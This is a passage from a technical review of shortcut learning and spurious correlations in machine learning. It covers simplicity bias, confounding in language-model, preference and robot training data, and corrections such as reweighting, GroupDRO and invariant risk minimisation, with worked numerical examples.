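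An early proposed explanation was that training favours simpler features. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as the feature allows. In one of their datasets, each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to predict the label. To see which half a trained network used, they randomised one half at a time. Randomising the vehicles left the network's performance unchanged, but randomising the digits reduced it to guessing, which showed that it had learned nothing usable about the vehicles.

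In their artificial datasets, networks relied on a simple feature that allowed at most 95% accuracy rather than on several more complex ones that each allowed 100%. Training an ensemble of networks did not help, and neither did adversarial training (training on inputs altered to cause errors).

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separated two properties that earlier work had often mixed: a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, and its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. They counted a network as biased only if it relied on a feature more than the statistically best classifier for the same data did. Networks were biased towards a shortcut that was right 85% of the time but had 64 times the amplitude of a core feature that was right 90% of the time, and deeper networks were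 more biased than shallow ones. In images of a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the label, a network also favoured the larger shape even when it was less predictive. This may be why backgrounds, which fill most of a photograph, are common shortcuts. Shrinking the background in Waterbirds pictures, or removing its colour, improved accuracy on birds in the wrong habitat.

Linear models showed almost no such bias in these experiments, which seems to contradict Puli and colleagues' result. The difference probably comes from the data. Hermann and colleagues used noisy features whose classes overlap, so the loss has a definite minimum, and a linear model can offset a larger feature with a smaller weight without increasing the loss. When the classes are perfectly separable, there is no such minimum, and the length of the weights determines which solution training reaches.

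Availability also depends on the dataset. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (February 2026) studies shortcuts with the neural tangent kernel, an approximation to how very wide networks learn. It finds that a shortcut becomes more available, by the paper's own measure, as its correlation with the label rises. The correlation therefore affects both how well the shortcut predicts the label and what the network learns first.

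### Learning rates and other training choices

If the preference for the shortcut comes from the training procedure, changing the procedure should change it. Puli and colleagues tried loss functions that penalise very large margins, to push the model towards equal margins on all examples. The best of these raised worst-group accuracy from 72.8% to 82.8% on CelebA and from 70.8% to 80.5% on Waterbirds. These figures are averages over only two runs, with settings tuned on validation data that recorded the groups. Puli and colleagues acknowledge that when a model has more weights than examples, more than one solution can give equal margins. In the three-number example above, the core-only weights and the memorising weights both give every training example a margin of 1.

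They also noticed that ordinary training improved by more than 20 points on CelebA with the right learning rate (the size of each training step) and weight decay (a pull of the weights towards zero). Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) studied the learning rate systematically in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*. In most of their experiments, they trained networks at a constant rate until the networks classified every training example correctly, then tested them on data without the spurious correlation. The shortcut is a digit's colour in Colored MNIST and a second, brighter digit in Double MNIST. Only 2.5% of the training examples in each went against the shortcut, compared with 10% in MNIST-CIFAR, which extends Shah and colleagues' digit-and-photograph design to ten classes. Accuracy generally rose with the learning rate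 until training became unstable.

| Dataset and network | Lowest accuracy over the rates tried | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, small fully connected network | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Colored MNIST, ResNet-18 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Colored MNIST, ResNet-50 | 55.7% | 86.4% |
| Double MNIST, ResNet-50 | 42.0% | 95.7% |
| MNIST-CIFAR, ResNet-18 | 26.2% | 47.5% |
| CelebA, Swin Transformer (worst group) | 40.9% | 48.2% |

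All the networks in the first five rows had fitted their counterexamples, but they had done so in different ways. Barsbey and colleagues propose that confident mistakes explain the difference. Early in training, a network follows the shortcut and gets the counterexamples wrong, and a large learning rate makes its scores grow quickly while it is still making these mistakes. Suppose 2.5% of examples have a margin of −2 and the rest have +2. The counterexamples then account for 30% of the total loss. If all scores triple, they account for 98%, because the loss on a mistake grows in proportion to the score while the loss on a correct answer shrinks exponentially. The next updates therefore act almost entirely against the shortcut. In support of this explanation, they found that the networks whose loss had at some point been most dominated by counterexamples were also the most accurate on the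 unbiased test.

Barsbey and colleagues' results conflict with Puli and colleagues' conjecture that large learning rates help by keeping margins equal. On Colored MNIST and Double MNIST, the losses on ordinary examples and counterexamples were closer together at low learning rates, though only slightly on Colored MNIST. Tuning other settings also worked nearly as well as tuning the learning rate. On Colored MNIST with a ResNet-18, the best accuracy was 92.2% from tuning the learning rate, 91.2% from tuning momentum, and 91.8% from tuning focal loss, which emphasises hard examples. The gain from tuning the learning rate was far smaller on CelebA, the only natural dataset in the table, than on most of the constructed datasets. A tuned learning rate is a strong baseline that takes little effort, and any method for repairing the data should have to beat it.

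### What a small remaining correlation can do

The toy model also shows how far the data have to change. Let r be the share of ordinary training examples minus the share of flipped ones, which is the correlation between the shortcut's sign and the label. After the first gradient step, the weights point along (a, r·b), and the margin of a flipped example is proportional to a² − r·b². If r is zero, the ordinary and flipped examples cancel exactly, so the shortcut gets no weight at this step or any later one. But if the shortcut is ten times as large as the core feature, the model misclassifies flipped examples after the first step whenever r is above 0.01. Even a 51 to 49 split gives an r of 0.02. With that many counterexamples, later steps can correct the error quickly, unless the model can fit them more easily by memorising them.

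Simulations by Sagawa and colleagues support this. When 90% of the training examples followed the shortcut, large models had a worst-group error of about 55%, compared with 28.5% for the best small model. The gap narrowed as that share fell, and with perfectly balanced groups the large models did better than all the small ones. Removing the confounding from the data therefore removes the reward for using the shortcut, while only weakening it leaves a reward that an available feature can amplify.

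*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that a network's bias toward simple patterns can harm some groups even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut, because some groups are more complex for the network to learn than others.

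## Where hidden common causes enter language, preference and robot data

In the X-ray example, pooling scans from two hospitals created the spurious correlation, and leaving the hospital's name out of the files hid the cause. People build large training sets for language models and robots in much the same way. They merge many sources, each with its own wording, audience or camera position and its own mix of correct answers.

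### Wording that gives away the task

One way to teach a language model to follow instructions is to train it on examples from existing datasets, inserted into fixed sentence templates. FlanV2, a collection of this kind, has one set of templates for judging the sentiment of tweets and another for summarising news articles. An example's source dataset therefore determines both the wording of the request and the right kind of answer, so a model can guess the kind of answer from the wording.

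In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do this. They describe wording by its grammatical pattern, the sequence of parts of speech in a sentence. Their motivating example is a model that answers "France" to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which copies the grammatical pattern of "Where is Paris located?".

To control the correlation, they wrote 21,606 training sentences about pairs of entities from Wikipedia, such as Paris and France. Each type of relation (country, native language, genre and so on) had its own grammatical pattern with neutral wording. For the relation "country", for example, they wrote only that Paris "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" France. They then trained three sizes of OLMo-2, an open language model, on these sentences and tested whether the models could complete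 the pairs. In each cell of the table, the first number is the accuracy with the relation's own pattern, and the second is the accuracy with a pattern from another subject area.

| Wording of the test sentence | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.93, 0.42 | 0.92, 0.51 | 0.94, 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.91, 0.40 | 0.91, 0.43 | 0.93, 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.90, 0.41 | 0.90, 0.49 | 0.93, 0.56 |
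| Random words, same parts of speech | 0.24, 0.25 | 0.22, 0.27 | 0.13, 0.24 |
| Paraphrase with different grammar | 0.53, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.63 | 0.84, 0.50 |

When sentences kept the relation's own grammatical pattern, swapping in antonyms made almost no difference, so the answers depended little on what the sentence claimed. Accuracy roughly halved when the sentences used a pattern from another subject area. But putting random words in the right grammatical positions also ruined performance, so these models were not relying on grammar alone.

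The experiment shows that models learn the correlation, but it may make the fault look worse than it is. Because the sentences were neutral, only the pattern and the entities indicated the intended relation. A person who had studied the same sentences might also use the pattern to decide whether to answer with someone's birthplace or native language.

Because Shaib and colleagues could not control the training data of existing models, they tried each input from FlanV2's source datasets with every available template. If the model answered correctly, they counted the template as in-domain for that input, and otherwise as cross-domain. They then replaced words in both groups of templates with synonyms. On tweet sentiment, OLMo-2-7B scored 0.85 with the in-domain templates and 0.48 with the cross-domain ones, while GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.36.

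This evidence is weaker because synonyms of a wording that worked will probably work too, so the sorting would produce a gap in any model sensitive to wording, whatever the reason. OLMo-2 is also the only tested model known to have trained on these datasets. Shaib and colleagues report that borrowed wording can also change whether a model refuses a request. They recommend varying the grammar within each subject area, but they did not test this by training a model on such data.

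How texts are selected for a corpus can create similar correlations, as with the films that needed 100 reviews. Emily McMilin argued in 2022 that whether anyone writes about a person depends on their gender and on when and where they lived. Gender then correlates with dates and places in the text, even if it doesn't in the population. She found that when language models filled in a missing pronoun, the probabilities they gave "he" and "she" changed with the year or country in the sentence, although neither indicates anyone's gender.

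### Variables that the text does not contain

Sometimes the common cause leaves too little trace in the text for a model to recover it. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, who extended omitted-variable bias to language models, distinguish two cases. The variable may lie outside the text, such as an attribute of the writer or the person who labelled the text, or it may be in the text but be lost when the model converts words into numbers.

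Either case undermines the usual correction for a shift in inputs, which is to reweight the training examples to resemble the new data. In the hospital example, suppose the third hospital is like hospital B except that it marks every scan. The correction gives marked scans in the training data a weight of 2 and unmarked scans a weight of 0. The rule "marked means ill" is wrong on 26% of the marked training scans, so the correction estimates an error of 26%, but the true error at the third hospital is 80%. If the files recorded the hospital, the correction would use only the 100 marked scans from hospital B, 80 of which come from healthy patients, and would estimate the error correctly.

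Lin and colleagues do not remove this bias. They bound it, using a result from causal inference:

worst-case loss = estimated loss + ρ · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν

The five factors are easiest to follow with the hospital numbers filled in.

- σ is the typical gap between an example's actual loss and the loss that the recorded variables predict. Here it is 0.44.
- ν is the root mean square of the weights, which grows as the new data move away from the old. Here it is 1.41.
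- C_Y² is the share of the unexplained variation in loss that the omitted variable would explain. The hospital would explain 17%, so C_Y is 0.41.
- C_D² is the proportional increase in the mean squared weight if the weights took the omitted variable into account. Here the mean goes from 2 to 20, an increase of 9 times the original value, so C_D is 3.
- ρ is the correlation between the two corrections that the omitted variable would make, one to the predicted loss and one to the weight. Here it is 0.71.

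The product is 0.54, and adding it to 0.26 gives exactly the true error of 0.80. In general the bound can be looser. The pooled data determine only σ and ν. The other three factors depend on the missing variable, so the analyst has to assume a value for their product. A value of 0 gives an error of 0.26 and a value of 0.87 gives 0.80, and the pooled table provides no evidence for choosing between them.

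Lin and colleagues choose a plausible value by comparing a crude numerical representation of the text with a richer one and measuring how much the crude one leaves out. They then train models to minimise the worst-case loss. One test used EmoBank, a set of sentences rated for how positive they seem to readers. They trained on sentences whose writers meant to sound positive and tested on the rest. Performance improved as the assumed product rose to about 0.8, then declined. For hate-speech detection, where they trained on Reddit comments and tested on comments from the site Gab, the best value was only about 0.06.

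Finding these peaks required labels from the new environment, which the method is supposed to do without. The calibration compares two representations of a text, so it can't measure a variable that neither contains, such as what the writer intended.

### Scores and clicks as training signals

Companies that want a model to write better headlines or product descriptions often have years of records showing what they published and how people responded. Loghmani (2025), in *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data*, gives the example of titles for holiday rentals. Listings with "affordable" in the title may get more bookings because they are cheap. Price affects both the wording and the bookings, so a model trained on records without prices might advertise a luxury villa as affordable.

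Loghmani tested this mechanism on Academia Stack Exchange, a website where users vote on answers to each other's questions. Answers posted on Mondays score higher than those posted on Fridays. Question scores show the same weekly pattern and rise and fall with page views, so traffic is a more likely reason than better writing. He added "Happy Monday!" to the start of every Monday answer. The weekday then determined whether an answer had the greeting and also affected its score through traffic.

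Loghmani trained one group of models by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate the answers, and another by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the higher-scoring answer in a pair relative to the lower-scoring one. On 3,000 new questions, the model used "Happy" in 1.1% of its answers before fine-tuning, 13.7% after supervised fine-tuning and 21.2% after DPO. Supervised fine-tuning roughly reproduced the frequency in the data, where about one answer in seven was from a Monday. DPO exceeded it because the greeting appeared more often in the preferred answer than in the rejected one. Loghmani planted the greeting himself, so the experiment shows that fine-tuning can pick up such a weekday signal, but not that Monday answers naturally contain one.

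Preference training can be more or less vulnerable to spurious correlations than supervised fine-tuning, depending on the task. Shuieh and colleagues compared the two in 2025 on synthetic tasks in which either 10% or 90% of the examples carried a spurious correlation. Preference-based methods were relatively robust in mathematical reasoning, while supervised fine-tuning did better on tasks that required using a long context.

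Measuring the harm from confounding in real records requires knowing the true effects. Loghmani used data from the website Upworthy, which had randomly shown different readers different headlines for the same story. He kept one headline from each trial to imitate ordinary records, and trained a language model with 12 billion parameters to predict its click rate. He trained another copy on the full comparisons. In predicting which of two headlines had won a new trial, the first copy reached an AUC of 0.74 and the second 0.82, so ordinary records were still useful. Confounding may not explain the whole gap, because the first copy was trained on only about 26% as many headlines and with a different objective.

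A clearer sign of confounding came from tuning the penalty on large weights. A penalty of 18,000 gave the lowest error on ordinary held-out records, but 50,000 worked best on the randomised trials. At the higher penalty, the model's predictions followed the monthly ups and downs in click rates less closely. The held-out records contained the same monthly pattern as the training data, so learning that pattern lowered a model's error on them. Someone tuning without randomised trials would therefore have set the penalty too low.

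### Subtracting a confounder that is on record

Loghmani's proposed correction, DeconfoundLM, estimates how much a confounder contributes to the outcome, subtracts that amount and trains on the remainder. In his experiments, he estimates the contribution with an instrumental variable, which affects the outcome only through the variable being studied. The method needs a record of the confounder, so it could correct for the price of a rental or the date of a post only if the data included it.

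He tested it on simulated clicks for sports headlines, where

clicks = sentiment + 0.1 · popularity + noise

and the aim was to write headlines with positive sentiment. In one simulation, popularity depended only on the region of the team in the headline. In the other, it also fell by 10.5 for each unit of sentiment, to imitate sad events that attract a large audience. Substituting this into the equation gives sentiment a coefficient of 1 − 0.1 × 10.5 = −0.05. As in the dose example, the fitted effect then has the wrong sign.

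| Training signal | Sentiment when popularity depends on region only | Sentiment when popularity also depends on sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.476 | 0.476 |
| Clicks | 0.727 | 0.493 |
| Clicks, with popularity added to the text | 0.802 | 0.494 |
| Clicks, with popularity as a numerical input | 0.822 | 0.521 |
| DeconfoundLM | 0.842 | 0.850 |
| True sentiment plus noise | 0.881 | 0.881 |

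In the second simulation, showing popularity to the model hardly helped, probably because the headline's region and sentiment almost fully determined popularity and left little independent variation to learn from. DeconfoundLM came close to the result of training on the true signal.

The success depends on a causal assumption that the data can't confirm. In the story behind the simulation, a sad event causes both the gloomy headline and the large audience. But the same equations would describe a world where gloomy headlines themselves draw readers. Subtracting popularity would then remove part of a real effect, and the model would learn to write headlines that reduce clicks. Someone has to know which story is true. (Counterfactual preference pairs, in which one answer is an edited copy of the other, avoid the need to record the confounder but require someone to choose the feature to edit.)

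### Robots that infer the task from the scene

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine drew attention to the causal problems of imitation learning in 2019 with an example of a car that has a brake light on the dashboard. In recordings of an expert driver, the light is on whenever the driver is braking, so a model trained to copy the driver may learn to brake when the light is on if its input includes the dashboard. When the model drives alone, the light stays off and the car doesn't stop. The common cause is an obstacle in the road, which led to both the earlier braking that turned on the light and the braking that followed. A model without the dashboard in its input has to rely on the road, so it can drive better with less information.

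In newer robot datasets, the common cause is often the project that collected the data. Open X-Embodiment (OXE) combines more than a million recordings from many laboratories, each with its own room, camera positions and tasks. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, found that images vary little within each OXE sub-dataset and barely overlap between sub-datasets. They asked three models trained on OXE to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated scene. All three instead tried to pick up a Coke can, a task from a different sub-dataset.

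They measure the correlation between camera viewpoint and task by mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about the other. Take two equally large sub-datasets that share neither viewpoints nor tasks. A viewpoint reveals which sub-dataset a recording belongs to, and so does a task, so each reveals exactly one bit about the other. Xing and colleagues divide this by the average entropy (a measure of variety, also in bits) of viewpoints and tasks, which gives

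normalised mutual information = 4 / (4 + C)

where C is the sum of the four entropies, one for viewpoints and one for tasks in each sub-dataset. With a single viewpoint and a single task in each, C is 0 and the result is 1, the maximum. With eight equally common viewpoints and eight equally common tasks in each, every entropy is 3 bits, C is 12 and the result is 0.25.

They conclude from this that variety within sub-datasets weakens the spurious correlation, but the formula supports a more limited claim. In the second case, the viewpoint still provides one bit of information about the task, enough to rule out half of the tasks. The ratio falls because that bit is a smaller share of the information the model needs. Reducing the bit itself requires the sub-datasets to overlap.

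In simulation, reliance on the viewpoint fell when each sub-dataset covered a wider range of viewpoints, and also when the two ranges were closer together. But when each task had its own viewpoint, increasing the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 reduced the success rate of a model called MiniVLA to zero on new combinations of task and viewpoint.

Xing and colleagues also tested two fixes on a real robot arm. They fine-tuned π0, a general-purpose robot model, on one task filmed from viewpoint A and another filmed from viewpoint B, then swapped the viewpoints at test time.

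| Training data | Degree of shortcut use (0 to 1) | Success with viewpoints swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Two tasks, one viewpoint each | 0.6 | 0.20 |
| Plus a third object filmed from both viewpoints | 0 | 0.75 |
| Plus artificial views of each task from the other viewpoint | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The third object links the sub-datasets because it appears in both. If the four combinations of task and viewpoint are equally common, the viewpoint provides only half a bit of information about the task. More importantly, each viewpoint now has two tasks, so the model must use the instruction to choose between them. The first two tasks still never appear from each other's viewpoint in training, which makes the improvement more impressive. Artificial views supply those missing combinations directly but depend on the quality of the image generator. Both results come from a small experiment with one robot and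 one known shortcut.

### The same data in different models

In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) show that the data alone doesn't determine whether a model uses a shortcut, because models trained on the same recordings behave differently. They studied vision-language-action models, which build on a pretrained model of images and text and output robot movements. Each model learned two simulated tasks filmed from very different viewpoints, and the tests swapped the viewpoints. The shortcut rate is the share of those tests in which the robot attempted the task that matched the viewpoint instead of the one it was told to do.

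| Model | Shortcut rate | Success with viewpoints swapped | The same after task scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0% | 10% | 73% |
| SmolVLA with an earlier image-and-text model | 45% | 4% | 64% |
| MiniVLA | 100% | 0% | 26% |
| π0 | 99% | 0% | 48% |
| π0.5 | 100% | 0% | 28% |

SmolVLA never performed the viewpoint's usual task in the swapped tests, but it completed the instructed task in only 10% of them. To find out where the models differ, Gerigk and colleagues blocked the flow of information from the image or the instruction at one layer of the network at a time. In the three models they examined, image information pushed the planned action towards the viewpoint's usual task in the early layers. The instruction largely reversed this in SmolVLA's later layers, but the correction was weak in π0.

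The proposed remedy, task scrubbing, changes the training procedure and leaves the recordings as they are. An auxiliary classifier is trained to predict the task from the image features. The image-processing part of the model receives the opposite training signal, so its features keep changing in ways that make the task harder to predict. This makes the instruction a more dependable guide to the task than the image features. A new classifier trained afterwards could still recover the task from the images, so the information remains.

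On a physical robot, cup colour and a towel in the background both indicated the task during training. Scrubbing raised success on swapped combinations from 47.5% to 92.5% for SmolVLA, and from 0% to 100% for a variant with the earlier image-and-text model. Each of these figures comes from a single training run. In simulation, the simpler approach of penalising the model's attention to images left π0 with a 68% shortcut rate.

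Scrubbing is less reliable than its best results suggest. It worked in only two of three training runs for π0.5, and that model's average success on the original combinations fell from 66% to 45%. Gerigk and colleagues also chose the strength of the scrubbing signal based on performance on swapped combinations. Someone who didn't know the shortcut couldn't construct that test, and the study gives no way to set the strength without it. The experiments covered only two tasks.

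### Whether scale removes the problem

Larger models trained on more data may not outgrow these errors, even though they have kept improving on most tests. The main reason is that the right prediction depends on how common each value of the hidden cause is, which varies between environments. Adding data from the environment where the model will be used doesn't help if nothing distinguishes those data from the rest. Suppose 1,000 scans from the third hospital join the training set, so that 940 of the 2,000 marked scans now come from ill patients. A model given only the marker will put the chance of illness at 47% for every marked scan, although it is 80% in hospital A and 20% in the other two.

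Defenders of scale reply that a large model receives much more information than a marker. A web page contains clues to its date, author and site, and a model that infers these can adjust its predictions, so the hidden cause is no longer hidden in practice. This is true in many cases, and it weakens the argument considerably. But Zech and colleagues' network also inferred which hospital a scan came from, and this made its predictions worse in Indiana. Inferring the source helps when the new source resembles one from training and the model has learned what that source implies. It can't help if the input contains no trace of the hidden cause.

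Language models also have a source of causal knowledge that an X-ray classifier lacks. People write about experiments and mechanisms and warn each other that correlation isn't causation, and a model has to learn some of this to predict their text. Most people also learned that the moon causes the tides by reading about it. But a model may not apply such knowledge when its training rewards something else. For example, it might be able to explain why Monday answers get more votes and still greet everyone with "Happy Monday!" after preference training.

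Where a hidden cause leaves many different traces in the data, larger models may converge on the true causal structure, because it accounts for many correlations at once and should therefore describe the data more compactly than a long list of shortcuts. This can't hold everywhere. In the dose example, the models with and without a confounder generate identical data, and the wrong model is the simpler one.

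Another option is to keep training the model on new data after release. If it still minimises average loss, it will learn each new spurious correlation as it appears, which may be good enough when the world changes slowly. Sudden changes are harder to handle. One occurs when a model that has only made predictions starts to act on them, because its actions alter the correlations it learned. But acting also generates interventional data, and it is an open question how little of that data would correct a model that has already learned a lot from observation.

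Experiments on models of different sizes give only limited evidence that scale reduces reliance on spurious correlations. In Shaib and colleagues' controlled test, the largest model lost about as much accuracy as the smallest when the grammar came from another subject area. In Loghmani's main experiment, larger models did better with both ordinary records and randomised trials, but the gap between the two stayed about the same. Gerigk and colleagues found less shortcut use in SmolVLA than in the much larger π0, but the small MiniVLA was as prone to shortcuts as π0, so size was a poor predictor of shortcut use. The best evidence for scale comes from Lin and colleagues, who compared several language models on maths problems whose underlying logic had been altered. GPT-4.1, the strongest of them, was the least affected by omitted variables, apparently because it could detect that the altered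 problems were different.

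## Balancing data, gathering several environments and recording proxies

The mildest ways to repair training data leave each example unchanged. They adjust which examples a model trains on and how much each one counts, or record where each one came from.

### Weighting examples by label and shortcut

A weight multiplies an example's loss. If s is the value of the shortcut and y is the label, the weight

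w(y, s) = P(y)·P(s) / P(y, s)

makes the two independent in the weighted data. Examples with label y and shortcut value s make up a share P(y, s) of the data, and the weight turns this share into P(y)·P(s), which is what it would be if label and shortcut were unrelated. The overall proportion of each label stays the same.

In the pooled hospital data, half of the scans come from ill patients and half have a marker, so P(y)·P(s) is 0.25 for all four groups. The common pairs (ill and marked, healthy and unmarked) each make up 0.37 of the data and get a weight of 0.25/0.37 = 0.68. The rare pairs each make up 0.13 and get a weight of 0.25/0.13 = 1.92. After weighting, each group counts as 500 scans, and the marker carries no information about illness.

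These weights require a record of the marker for every scan but not of the hospital, so they can be used when the confounder is hidden. However, they only correct for the marker. In the weighted data, 64% of hospital A's scans still come from ill patients, compared with 36% of hospital B's. A network that recognises the hospital from something else in the image, as Zech and colleagues' network could, can still use it to predict illness better. If the files did record the hospital, weights based on label and hospital (0.625 for the common pairs and 2.5 for the rare ones) would make illness independent of the hospital, and therefore of the marker and any other trace of the hospital that has no link to illness within each hospital.

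Large weights make training noisier, because a few examples determine more of the result. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which is 1,539 for the marker weights and 1,280 for the hospital weights, out of 2,000 scans. The problem is worse in Waterbirds, where giving all four groups equal influence means counting each of the 56 pictures of a waterbird on land about 21 times. Weighting cannot help when a group has no examples.

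Sagawa and colleagues found that weights also have little effect on a network large enough to fit every training example. Discarding examples avoids this problem because it changes the dataset. Keeping 260 scans from each of the four groups balances the hospital data but discards almost half of the scans.

### GroupDRO, Just Train Twice and last-layer retraining

Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO), which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, adjusts each group's weight during training. It minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss, instead of the average loss. A group can therefore gain weight because it is hard to classify, even if it isn't rare. Ye and colleagues point out that the method assumes group information is available in training.

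Just Train Twice (JTT) trains an ordinary model, treats the training examples that model gets wrong as likely to go against the shortcut, and trains a second model with extra weight on those examples. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) takes an ordinarily trained network and refits only its last layer, the linear step from features to label, on a smaller dataset with balanced groups.

In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) compared these methods using the same pretrained image network and optimiser (the rule for updating the weights), with three runs each. The table gives worst-group accuracy. UrbanCars has two shortcuts, the background and an object that appears with the car.

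| Method | Where it needs group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Nowhere | 74.1% | 44.8% | 20.0% |
| JTT | Validation data | 80.6% | 49.8% | 71.2% |
| GroupDRO | Training data | 86.3% | 87.6% | 80.5% |
| DFR | Validation data | 92.2% | 89.9% | 86.9% |

With the shared optimiser, ERM scores 74.1% on Waterbirds, 14 points above the 2019 figure, so a new method could appear to beat the old baseline just by using better training settings. The shared settings may have put JTT at a disadvantage, however, because its results depend on how long the first model trains. Alavi proposes a competing method and discloses that AI tools helped to implement the baselines, so the exact ranking needs independent confirmation.

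DFR's high scores suggest that an ordinary network often learns the core feature but gives it too little weight in the last layer, though this depends on the network. Alavi trained networks from scratch to distinguish cats from dogs in images with four artificial shortcuts, all stronger than the animal. The animals alone were enough for about 73% accuracy, but worst-group accuracy was 43.6% for DFR, 34.4% for GroupDRO and 0.2% for JTT. Alavi attributes these failures to nearly empty groups. Each shortcut matched the label 95% of the time, so if they varied independently, all four would mismatch the label in only one image in 160,000, and the training set had 8,000 images. The networks had also failed to learn usable features of the animals, so refitting the last layer couldn't have fixed the networks.

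Another weakness of JTT is that its first model can make mistakes for reasons unrelated to the shortcut. On one version of Spawrious, a benchmark with misleading backgrounds, JTT's worst-group accuracy was 26.6%, compared with 34.1% for ERM.

### Invariant risk minimisation

If nobody has identified the shortcut, comparing recorded environments can still expose it, as comparing the two hospitals exposes the marker. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) turns such comparisons into a training objective. It learns a representation Φ, which converts the input into features, and a classifier w that predicts the label from them:

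minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, where w must minimise Rᵉ(w′∘Φ) over all classifiers w′ in every training environment e

The constraint excludes features that call for different classifiers in different environments. Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate it with

X₁ = noise of variance σ²

Y = X₁ + noise of variance σ²

X₂ = Y + noise of variance 1

where σ² is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. X₁ causes the target Y, and X₂ is an effect of it.

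| Features in the regression | Coefficients when σ² = 10 | Coefficients when σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 |

Only the regression on X₁ has the same coefficient in both environments. ERM on the pooled data gives X₁ a weight of 0.06 and X₂ a weight of 0.94, so its predictions are badly wrong if someone intervenes to set X₂. Minimising the loss in the worse of the two environments doesn't solve this. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, it amounts to minimising some weighted average of the two losses, and minimising any such average gives X₂ a weight between 0.91 and 0.95.

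The constraint is hard to enforce exactly because checking it means solving another minimisation problem in every environment. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes the classifier at w = 1 and adds a penalty:

minimise Σₑ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ·(slope of Rᵉ(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)²]

In this example, the slope is zero in an environment when scaling all the predictions up or down would not reduce the loss there. For the prediction c·X₂, the slope is zero at c = 0.952 in one environment and c = 0.976 in the other, so only c = 0 makes it zero in both. Among all linear combinations of X₁ and X₂, only X₁ and the constant 0 have no penalty in either environment, and the loss term rules out the constant. λ sets how much training accuracy to give up for stability.

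The hospital example is harder because the hospitals differ in the share of patients who are ill. Suppose a shadow on the lung appears in 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. The shadow is a core feature, but 97% of patients with it are ill in hospital A and only 69% in hospital B. The best classifier based on the shadow therefore differs between the hospitals, and IRM penalises the shadow along with the marker. Weighting each hospital's scans so that half come from ill patients fixes this, because 90% of patients with the shadow are then ill in both hospitals.

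IRM also has trouble when the hidden confounder affects the core feature. In the dose example, the fitted slope is −0.5 where doctors raise the dose by one unit per unit of severity (a = 1) and −0.2 where they raise it by two (a = 2). No nonzero multiple of the dose is best in both places, so exact IRM would ignore the dose instead of finding its true effect of 1. Arjovsky and colleagues' theorem excludes this case by assuming that the core features are independent of the noise in the target. In some simulations they deliberately violated the assumptions by including a hidden confounder, and IRM still estimated the causal weights more accurately than ERM.

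### How many environments IRM needs

For linear data with d input dimensions and a representation that keeps r independent features, the theorem requires more than d − r + d/r environments, which is more than 100 when d = 100 and r = 10. The environments must also differ in the right way. Two random halves of a dataset don't count because they have the same distribution, and splitting the data by an arbitrary variable can introduce new spurious correlations. Arjovsky and colleagues call the required number of environments pessimistic, since two were often enough in their experiments.

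In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) studied a linear classification model in which core features have a fixed relation to the label, while the relation between environmental features and the label varies across environments. They found that the best predictor that uses only the core features is the optimal solution under invariant risk minimization (IRM) if and only if there are more environments than environmental features.

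For example, suppose that scans of ill patients are brighter and have more contrast than those of healthy patients. The average differences are 1 unit of brightness and 3 of contrast in hospital A, and 3 and 1 in hospital B, with the same random variation in both. Either feature alone can be recognized as spurious because its difference changes between hospitals. But the sum of the two differs by 4 units in both, so the same classifier is best for both hospitals. Using the sum also reduces the loss, so IRM's best solution includes it. A third hospital with differences of 1 and 1 would expose the sum as spurious, because its difference there would be 2. A photograph may have thousands of environmental features, and few datasets have that many recorded sources.

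This threshold may help explain IRM's good results on coloured digits, where there were two environments and only one shortcut. However, the proof of the threshold doesn't cover image networks. For non-linear data, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the core features on inputs close to the training environments and matches ERM everywhere else. Almost all training examples are close to those environments, so the predictor's penalty is close to zero. In a sufficiently different environment almost no examples are, and if the spurious correlation is also strongly reversed there, the predictor is nearly always wrong. This result shows that IRM's objective doesn't rule out such a predictor, but it doesn't establish whether training would find it.

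The theorems assume unlimited data from each environment. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) points out that a predictor can be invariant in the full distribution but not in a finite sample. In the example with X₁ and X₂, with 1,000 records per environment, the two fitted coefficients for X₁ typically differ by about 0.045 by chance, while the real difference for X₂ is only 0.024. The causal feature will therefore look less stable than the spurious one more often than not. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) found that, with too little data per environment, IRMv1 could fail to find an invariant predictor even when its penalty was close to zero and environments outnumbered spurious features.

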